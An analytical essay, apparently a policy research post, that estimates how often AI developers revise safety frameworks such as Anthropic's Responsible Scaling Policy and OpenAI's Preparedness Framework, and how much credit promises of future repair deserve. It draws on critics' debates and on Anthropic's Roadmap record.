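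Legal pressure on OpenAI has also grown. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported in November 2026 that California had sued the company. The state's attorney general described the Hugging Face intrusion as one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". A court order or settlement could require changes OpenAI would not make voluntarily, but a long case could equally make its lawyers reluctant to add promises while the court considers the existing ones.

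Legal duties may not increase either. Anthropic's leaked draft of a federal bill would have overridden much state law, according to thezvi. Congress could impose stricter or looser duties to replace the current ones, which require developers to publish and follow frameworks.

Nobody knows which of these will happen, so it is more useful to test how much the answer depends on the rate. Doubling the rate to 1.15 revisions a year raises the five-year chance of a revision above 99%, and the chance of a repair at a fix share of 0.2 from 44% to 68%. Halving the original rate lowers the chance of a revision to 76% and the chance of a repair to 25%. The rate could quite possibly fall this much, because several technical standards went longer between editions as they matured.

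The forecast could also fail if one developer bought another and dropped the acquired company's framework before anyone revised it. If 5% of frameworks ended this way each year, the five-year chance of a major revision would fall from 94% to 88%, and the chance of a repair, at a fix share of 0.2, would fall from 44% to 39%. The 5% is illustrative because no good count of abandoned AI frameworks exists.

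After a merger, a reviewer should compare the old commitments with whatever now governs the acquired company's models. If the buyer has a stronger framework, a flaw in the old commitments could stop affecting those models even though nobody revised the original text. A reviewer would need to make the same comparison if OpenAI put its main commitments in a new safety-case framework and left the Preparedness Framework unchanged.

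### Calendar years or model generations

A developer can train many generations of models in five years, so a forecast in calendar years can obscure how much it will build before it repairs a weakness. Suppose a developer trains a new generation every six months. With a repair rate of 0.115 a year, the chance of a repair before the next generation is less than 6%, and the developer would train an average of 17 generations before the repair. If it trained a new generation every three months but revised its framework no more often, the average would be about 35.

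Revisions might become more frequent as AI progress speeds up. Axios reported that OpenAI was rewriting its framework, most of which dates from 2023, now that its models were approaching or reaching the framework's critical thresholds. That suggests that new capabilities prompted the revision, rather than the passage of time. If most revisions work this way, faster progress will bring more of them per year, and the number of model generations built under each version may stay about the same.

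Other evidence suggests that revisions follow the calendar. Google DeepMind has kept within its one-year limit. Google also assessed Gemini 4 Argon in October 2026 against levels it had published in April, so a developer can evidently introduce a new generation of models without rewriting its framework.

Anthropic already uses model generations as a unit in the RSP. Its automated-research threshold compares present progress with the fastest pace the company had seen over at least three generations before AI contributed much to the research. Anthropic reworded the threshold in July 2026. An early version of its stock-market prospectus warned that the company "may imminently meet" the threshold, according to Zinner. Anthropic announced in November that it had met it.

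The available data cannot show whether revisions follow calendar time or model generations more closely, because companies define a generation differently and there have been only five major revisions. A forecaster can still report both the chance that a weakness will be fixed within five years and the number of generations likely to come before the fix. The number of generations is probably more relevant for a weakness that becomes dangerous only when models reach a certain ability.

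### Combining reference classes that disagree

The estimated chance of a major revision within five years depends heavily on which past cases are used. It is 92% based on the record of the leading three developers, 65% based on all twelve, and 51% based on technical standards, assuming random timing. Three of the five voluntary codes had a substantial revision within five years, which gives an estimate of 57% under Laplace's rule.

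One approach is to take a weighted average, giving more weight to the cases most like the developer in question. The weights below are judgements, and others could reasonably choose different ones.

| Reference class | Chance within five years | Weight for a leading developer | Weight for a smaller developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading three AI developers | 92% | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| All twelve AI developers | 65% | 0.2 | 0.5 |
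| Technical standards | 51% | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Voluntary codes | 57% | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| **Weighted average** | | **79%** | **63%** |

Each weight can be read as the chance that the next five years will resemble that set of cases. For a leading developer, a weight of 0.1 on technical standards means about a one-in-ten chance that its framework will come to change as slowly as a standard. That weight should rise if outside bodies take over writing the rules. Anthropic says that third-party oversight of all the leading developers would probably be the best way to implement its industry-wide recommendations.

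It is best to choose the weights before calculating the average, because someone who adjusts them afterwards can get any answer between 51% and 92% and will be tempted to stop at the one they expected. The leading three are also among the twelve, so agreement between those two classes is weaker evidence than agreement between AI developers and, say, banks.

A forecaster could also start from the older cases and update on the AI record. The rate for technical standards, one revision every seven years, could count as evidence of one revision in seven framework-years. Adding the leading three's five revisions in 8.72 years makes six revisions in 15.72 years. The gamma model then gives an 81% chance of a revision within five years, close to the weighted average.

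Counting the standards record as seven years of evidence is also a judgement. Halving that figure raises the estimated chance of a revision to 85%, and doubling it lowers the chance to 75%. The standards record is far longer than seven years, but counting all of it would make the AI record count for very little against evidence about committees that work very differently from an AI company. The weight should therefore depend on how relevant the older cases are as well as how many there are.

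The updating method has the advantage of being repeatable. When OpenAI publishes its promised revision, or another year passes without one, the forecaster adds the revision or the extra time and recalculates. A weighted average would require new judgements about the weights.

The choice of revision rate also affects the chance that a named weakness will be repaired within five years. With the combined rate, that chance is 31% at a fix share of 0.2 and 59% at 0.5, compared with 44% and 76% on the leading developers' record alone. A forecaster unsure about the fix share will gain more from studying how developers have treated that weakness than from refining the revision rate.

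## Weighing a promise of improvement against present weaknesses

A promise to improve a safety framework later deserves some credit, but usually much less than a fix today. If one major revision in five would fix a given weakness, the promise removes about 24% of the exposure over the next five years. A promise to fix it in one year removes about 53% if the developer meets two thirds of its deadlines. Both figures assume that the developer won't make the weakness worse in the meantime. People disagreed sharply about that assumption when Anthropic released version 3.0 of its RSP.

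### The case for accepting an imperfect framework

Holden Karnofsky helped METR develop the idea of responsible scaling policies (RSPs) in 2023. He later joined Anthropic and, according to GovAI, led the work on version 3.0 of its RSP. In February 2026 he published a long defence of the new version, saying he had always seen the first RSP as a "v1" that Anthropic would keep changing. He was defending his own work and his employer, but he also knows better than most outsiders what the policy did inside the company.

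Karnofsky argues that early rules are guesses. In 2023 he expected models to cross a visible line, early enough for companies to hold back and late enough for the evidence to convince governments. Instead, the evidence on biological weapons did not clearly show whether the risk was low or high. Karnofsky fears that a company that paused amid this uncertainty would look alarmist and help its less careful rivals.

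This is a good argument against writing exact triggers years in advance, but a less convincing one against pausing under uncertainty, because a precaution is most useful before anyone can prove the danger.

Karnofsky also argues that rigid commitments can misdirect effort. The RSP emphasised the theft of model weights, so Anthropic concentrated on a few measures against it, especially limits on how fast data can leave its network. He worries that the company neglected many small, dull improvements that would have protected it against more kinds of attack. He adds that staff who think a rule is unreasonable may follow its wording but ignore its purpose.

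Later events give him some support. Mathur reports that Anthropic had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems by the end of November 2026. One would expect this if the company had neglected routine security. But Amodei said that AI tools were finding problems on this scale across the industry, so the RSP may have had little to do with it.

Karnofsky thinks commitments work best when they are ambitious but achievable. He credits the RSP with making Anthropic's models much harder to jailbreak for chemical and biological weapons work, because a public goal got many departments to cooperate. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* likewise cites its ASL-3 safeguards as proof that the standard was feasible. But the next level of protection was so daunting that the urgency disappeared. Karnofsky compares this to a runner, who will probably finish faster when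 chasing a personal best than when chasing a world record.

A company that sets only achievable goals may leave out the safeguards that matter most. Anthropic still recommends those safeguards for the whole industry, but it has not promised to adopt them unilaterally.

Karnofsky's last argument is that if people treat every loosened commitment as dishonourable, developers will hesitate to correct their mistakes and will promise less in the first place. He says he would have pushed for a far less ambitious first RSP if he had expected this reaction.

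Critics should take that seriously, because it would be worse if developers wrote only timid first drafts. But thezvi points out that a developer that breaks a voluntary commitment has little to fear except public anger. Critics can reduce the problem by welcoming revisions that tighten a rule or rest on new evidence that a risk is lower, and by directing their anger only at other revisions.

Karnofsky rejects the suggestion that Anthropic can change the RSP whenever it likes. He began pushing for version 3.0 in February 2025, and it took a year even with a full-time advocate inside the company. That pace is reassuring for anyone worried about hasty changes, but less so for anyone waiting for a weakness to be fixed.

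### What other people relied on

Many critics accepted that Anthropic was right to announce the change openly, but they objected that other people had already made decisions based on the old commitments.

Anthropic had encouraged them to. When it released version 2.0 in October 2024, it told readers in *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) that it was keeping its commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, but the same version widened the escape clause.

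Anthropic staff seem to have given stronger assurances in private. thezvi quotes Oliver Habryka, who runs a forum where many AI safety researchers write, as saying that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the RSP bound the company like Ulysses tied to the mast. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI governance researcher, accused Anthropic and its staff of using the apparent firmness of the commitments to dismiss critics, recruit people who cared about safety, and argue for voluntary rules when governments were more open to regulation.

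Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, conceded in a public reply to him that the first RSP and many employees' statements in 2023 and 2024 had made the commitments sound much more ironclad than they were. Thomas said that this showed poor judgement and that the RSP had played some role in recruitment. He disputed the charge about regulation, because Anthropic had hoped that governments would copy its commitments into law once it had shown that they worked.

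These concessions are better evidence than the critics' word alone, since Thomas had reasons to say the opposite. They don't establish how many people changed jobs or made investments because of the RSP, and Karnofsky says he has seen few specific examples. Anthropic had also always reserved the right to revise the policy. That fairly answers the charge that it broke the literal terms of its promise, but it does little to help someone who took a job because of what staff told them.

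Habryka thinks the old RSP was unworkable and that Anthropic was right to abandon it, but he also thinks Anthropic should answer for having made the promise. An assessor can agree with both judgements. Whether version 3.0 was a good decision depends on its consequences, while how much to trust Anthropic's next promise depends on its record of keeping earlier ones. That record should include even well-justified reversals, because some of the harm from a promise that Anthropic could not keep fell on other people.

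### Freedom to retreat

A developer that can freely improve its framework can also weaken it. Public aspirations make a company more likely to act, thezvi wrote, but do little to constrain one that has decided not to. He also feared that Anthropic would stop maintaining the practical ability to pause, since no rule now required it to be ready. Karnofsky answered that embarrassment, annoyed leaders and poor performance reviews would still push staff to meet public goals.

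Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, was more pessimistic. He could recall only one exception to the rule that AI companies abandon expensive safety promises as soon as they have to keep them. This is too strong. Anthropic promised ASL-3 safeguards in 2023 and put them in place in 2025, although doing so took engineering time and wrongly blocked some customers. But it had narrowed the security standard eight days earlier, so the safeguards met a lower standard than it had first promised.

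The events of November 2026 offer another test. In his April post, thezvi promised to admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at a significant disadvantage to itself. Anthropic has since delayed pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. According to Mathur, Amodei considers this substantial because the leading American companies are often only a few months apart.

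The delay supports Karnofsky, because Anthropic slowed down without a rule forcing it to. It also fits what thezvi expected, since he had written that he placed more hope in a stand a company takes now than in one it says it will take later. The delay is weaker evidence about harder cases, such as a race in which Anthropic would lose its lead by stopping.

GovAI takes an intermediate view. Its researchers saw three options for Anthropic: keep the pause commitment and honour it, keep it and use the escape clause when the time came, or drop it openly and add other measures. They preferred the third, partly because the escape clause would have tempted Anthropic to argue that its own contribution to the danger was small even when it wasn't. But they also thought Anthropic could have made more unconditional promises with little downside, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals,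 or a rule that the board must approve the release of any model above a certain capability level.

That criticism is hard to answer with Karnofsky's arguments. A staffing minimum does not require guessing where a dangerous capability begins, and it would not force Anthropic to fall behind its rivals. The case for flexibility is strongest for thresholds and technical measures, where developers are guessing, and much weaker for rules about who checks, who decides and how much the company spends.

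Developers could also tighten commitments immediately but give notice, say 90 days, before loosening them, except in emergencies. The notice would include the evidence for the change. Developers would keep most of the freedom to correct mistakes that Karnofsky wants them to have, and outsiders would have time to object. Under version 3.4 of its RSP, Anthropic may publish a new version on the day it takes effect.

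### When delay makes a repair harder

Some weaknesses are as easy to fix in three years as they are today. Others get harder to fix as people adapt to them.

Economists call this path dependence: an early choice keeps shaping later ones after the reasons for it have gone. Paul David's famous 1985 example was the QWERTY keyboard. Typists learned the layout because offices had QWERTY machines, and offices bought QWERTY machines because typists knew the layout. Other economists have disputed whether any rival layout was much better, but the process David described can happen even if none was.

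In 1989 Brian Arthur modelled how one technology can lock out a rival. In a simple version, each buyer values her favourite of two technologies at 10 points more than the other, and every earlier sale of a technology adds one point to its value, because there are more people to learn from and more parts to buy. Once one technology is more than 10 sales ahead, even people who prefer the other will choose it, and its lead can only grow. Chance may decide which one gets ahead, and the loser might have become the better technology if more people had used it.

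The wording of a single framework probably doesn't become hard to change in this way, since hardly anyone outside the company has built anything that depends on it. The risk is greater when other organisations copy the framework. Anthropic says that its RSP encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt somewhat similar standards. Once several companies share a weak standard, the first to tighten it takes on burdens that the others don't, and each can defend its own standard by pointing to the others.

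Copying a framework into law can make its weaknesses harder to remove. GovAI notes that California, New York and the European Union all drew on these frameworks when they wrote their rules. So far, those rules give developers legal duties concerning frameworks they still write themselves. A critic who thinks a company should not set its own thresholds must now persuade legislators as well as the company.

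Karnofsky has observed that governments find it much easier to require what developers already do than to require something new. He offers this as a reason to build good practices inside companies. As thezvi replied, it is also a reason for developers to commit to more, because what they leave out is less likely to become law.

A fix can also come too late if the weakness has caused irreversible harm. A developer can strengthen a weak security rule a year from now, but it cannot retrieve model weights that a thief has already copied. The assessor should therefore ask what harm a weakness could cause before it is fixed and whether anyone could undo that harm.

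Chris Painter of METR, quoted by thezvi, worried that without fixed thresholds the danger could rise gradually, with no single moment that sets off alarms. If he is right, waiting to fix a framework's weaknesses also reduces the pressure to fix them, because each new model looks only slightly riskier than the last.

### When waiting helps

Waiting can be the better choice if useful evidence is coming. Suppose a developer must choose between two safeguards that cost $10 million each. Only one will work, and the developer thinks each is equally likely to be the right one. In three months, a test will show which one works.

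If the developer builds one of the two now, it has a 50% chance of having to buy the other as well, so it wastes $5 million on average. In return, it has a 50% chance of being protected during the three months. Waiting is better if the weakness does less than $40 million of expected harm a year, because half of three months' harm is then less than $5 million. Above $40 million, the developer should build both at once, which costs $10 million more than waiting but protects it for the full three months.

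The expected harm from a catastrophic risk can easily be large, even when the chance of an accident is small. A 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an accident that does $1 trillion of damage amounts to $100 million of expected damage a year. A developer facing such a risk should usually put some protection in place now, even if it later turns out to be the wrong kind, and refine it as evidence comes in.

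Anthropic's work on isolated networks is an example of useful delay. In the May edition of its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic (2026) doubted that cutting its most sensitive systems off from outside networks would be feasible within one or two years, so a rule written then might well have left isolation out. It postponed the first phase of the project, then built prototypes to find out how much productivity it would lose. By the October edition, Anthropic (2026) was planning to run models in isolated environments in the near future.

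The delay helped only because Anthropic was paying for tests that had a deadline. Even tests do not always settle the question, as the inconclusive evidence on biological weapons shows. Before accepting "we need to learn more" as a reason to wait, an assessor should ask who is collecting the evidence, when it is due and which result would lead the developer to change the framework.

### Putting a number on the credit

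The value of a promise of improvement depends on how much of the exposure to the present weakness it is likely to remove. Based on the leading developers' record of revisions, the repair rate is 0.115 a year if one in five major revisions fixes the weakness, and 0.287 a year if half do.

If *a* is the repair rate, the chance that the weakness still stands after *t* years is exp(−*at*). Averaging that chance over a period of *T* years gives the share of the exposure that is left:

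Share of exposure left = (1 − exp(−*aT*)) ÷ (*aT*)

With a repair rate of 0.115 a year over five years, *aT* is 0.575 and exp(−0.575) is 0.563. The share of the exposure left is (1 − 0.563) ÷ 0.575, or about 76%, so the credit for the promise is 24%. With a repair rate of 0.287 a year, about 53% of the exposure is left and the credit is 47%.

Suppose a weakness adds one percentage point a year to the chance of a serious accident. Without any repair, it would add about five points over five years. The promise lowers that to about 3.8 points at the slower rate, while a repair today would lower it to zero, so an assessor who treats the promise as nearly as good as a repair is making a large mistake.

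The credit falls if some developers will never fix the weakness. Suppose that one developer in five will fix it at its next major revision and the other four never will. The average credit is then about 13%, even though the share of revisions that fix the weakness is initially the same. An assessor who can tell which kind a developer is should not use the average.

The chance that a developer will make the weakness worse can reduce the credit for expected improvement to zero. Suppose the developer is equally likely to repair the weakness or worsen it, each at a rate of 0.115 a year, and that whichever happens first lasts for the rest of the five years. If worsening it raises the danger by half, the credit drops from 24% to 10%. If worsening it doubles the danger, the credit is zero. Four of the five major revisions so far made it easier for developers to proceed without their planned safeguards,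 and none made it harder, so even zero credit may be too much for that weakness.

### When the danger comes

So far the calculation has treated every year as equally dangerous. If some years are more dangerous, they should get more weight in the average. The table shows the weighted average for five patterns of danger.

| When the danger comes | Credit at a repair rate of 0.115 | Credit at a repair rate of 0.287 |
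|---|---|---|
| All in the first year | 6% | 13% |
| Falls steadily to zero over five years | 17% | 35% |
| The same throughout | 24% | 47% |
| Rises steadily from zero over five years | 31% | 59% |
| All in the fifth year | 40% | 72% |

Timing matters about as much as the repair rate. A promise from a fairly willing developer gets only 13% credit if the danger comes in the first year, while a promise from a much less willing developer gets 40% credit if the danger comes in the fifth year.

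For automated AI research, the early rows look more relevant. In October, Anthropic thought it plausible that AI could automate or dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027, and in November it announced that it had met its own threshold. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times (2026). A promise to strengthen the rules on automated research within the next five years is therefore worth very little, even if the developer is sincere.

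Other dangers may peak later. For example, weaknesses in the rules for AI systems that run government services will matter more once governments depend on those systems. But the later rows probably overestimate improvement, because they are based on a constant repair rate. Developers have tended to loosen commitments shortly before the commitments became expensive to keep. If that expense rises just as a danger peaks, developers may be least willing to repair the weaknesses at that point.

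### Questions for an assessor

A general repair rate is a starting point, but some promises deserve more credit than the average and others less. An assessor can often tell which by asking the seven questions in the table, which applies them to Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap.

| Question | Why it matters | Anthropic's Roadmap |
|---|---|---|
| Is the weakness named? | Otherwise the developer can fix whatever is easiest | Partly. The goals cover security, monitoring and policy, but none would restore a commitment to pause |
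| Is there a date? | Outsiders can tell when the repair is late | Yes, for every open goal |
| Does someone own it? | Work that belongs to everyone often gets left undone | One officer is responsible for the RSP as a whole, but the public Roadmap names nobody for each goal |
| Is there money or staff behind it? | A goal without resources depends on spare time | Anthropic has published no minimum |
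| Does anyone outside check it? | A developer may judge its own work too kindly | Anthropic grades itself, and the yearly outside review of the RSP covers procedure, not results |
| Does missing the date cost anything? | Delay is tempting if it is free | Anthropic must report the failure, so the main cost is embarrassment |
| Is there a bar to weakening it? | The developer could lower the goal instead of meeting it | Only a promise to "strive" not to lower goals it cannot meet |

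In version 3.4 of the RSP, Anthropic requires its board to approve changes to the RSP but not changes to the Roadmap. It does share the unredacted Roadmap with all full-time employees, who would notice if a goal were quietly removed, and it keeps old goals in a public archive.

Adding up the answers would be misleading because the questions depend on one another. A deadline is of little use if outsiders can't tell whether the developer met it. Anthropic, for example, aims to reach what it calls an "eyes on everything" state by 1 January 2027, in which it keeps central records of all its critical AI development and uses AI to search them for threats. Outsiders would have to take Anthropic's word that it had met this goal.

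A lack of resources for safety is the easiest gap to close. Anthropic moved more than 100 additional employees to safety projects in November, which is better than promising to do so. But it can move them back, and a published minimum staffing level would make such a reversal visible.

### What happened to the Roadmap's goals

The Roadmap is the best available record of whether an AI developer meets its own deadlines. Anthropic set eight goals in February 2026 and added four over the next eight months. By 19 October it had closed seven of the twelve. The original targets below come from Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026).

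| Goal | Original target | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Start one to three ambitious security projects | 1 April 2026 | Met by 2 April |
| Report on rules for keeping customer data | 1 April 2026 | Met on 29 March |
| Assess and cost an extremely secure research environment | 15 May 2026 | Met on 30 September, after a postponement |
| Publish proposals for policymakers | 1 July 2026 | Recorded as met on 8 July |
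| Build a prototype that checks which model produced an output | 30 September 2026 | Met on 30 September |
| Keep Claude's training in line with its published constitution | 1 October 2026 | Partly met, then retired |
| Beat outside participants at finding jailbreaks | 1 January 2027 | Met on 6 October 2026 |

Anthropic therefore met six of the seven goals by its own account, four of them within about a week of the original date and one almost three months early. That is a good record, and some of the work was substantial. While building the prototype that checks outputs, Anthropic began attaching a digital signature to all the text its models produce internally, and this has already caught one rare, harmless fault. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* introduces its proposals for policymakers, which range from transparency rules to giving governments the power to block dangerous releases.

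Other goals were easier to meet. Anthropic had promised only that, after finishing the report on customer data, it would set a new goal or announce that it would not. It chose not to set one, explaining that it was already working on the problem and did not need a public deadline. Similarly, one of its open goals is to publish proposals for controlling the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, or explain why it decided against them. An explanation is useful, but Anthropic can keep this kind of promise without fixing the problem.

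Anthropic also met some goals more narrowly than it had described them. Its plans for the secure research environment included physical security, but it spent most of its effort on the computing side. It also changed the constitution goal before retiring it. At first, Anthropic had 90 days to publish any relevant internal update to the constitution. From July, the 90 days started only when the company deployed a model trained on the updated version. Anthropic called this change a clarification, but it also gave the company more time.

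The record gives less evidence of whether the goals came soon enough. Anthropic expected to have met most of them by the time AI could automate or dramatically accelerate research. When it announced on 10 November that it had met its automated-research threshold, it had finished the security projects, the policy proposals and the search for jailbreaks. It had not yet reported finishing its automated investigations of attacks or the "eyes on everything" monitoring, both due on 1 January, and it had retired its main alignment goal, although it still carries out alignment assessments. So about half of the protections were ready at the point Anthropic had planned them for.

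### Credit for a promise with a date

A dated promise needs a different calculation from an open-ended one. The credit for a dated promise is the chance that the developer meets the date, multiplied by the share of the period being assessed that falls after that date.

With five of seven goals met on time, Laplace's rule gives a 67% chance, (5 + 1) ÷ (7 + 2), that the next one will be too. If Anthropic promised to repair a weakness within one year, four of the next five years would come after the deadline, so the promise would get 67% × 4/5, or 53%, credit. If the deadline were three years away, the credit would be 27%, only slightly more than a promise with no deadline would get.

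The 67% figure is probably too high for the weaknesses that critics care about most. Anthropic chose its Roadmap goals because it thought it could achieve them, and it judged the results itself. An assessor might reasonably halve the figure for a fix that would limit Anthropic's freedom to release models. That would also halve the credit for the one-year promise, to about 27%.

By this standard OpenAI's undated promise to "evolve" its Preparedness Framework earns little beyond the general rate.

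Amodei recommends that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones, according to The Straits Times, but Anthropic's new waiting period is 14 days, which it says it may lengthen over time. The shortfall is unusually clear because Amodei has named the figure he thinks is right. But Anthropic has given no date for reaching that figure and stated no consequence for staying at 14 days. An assessor should count the 14 days as a present safeguard and give the additional 46 to 76 days very little credit until Anthropic says when it will add them.
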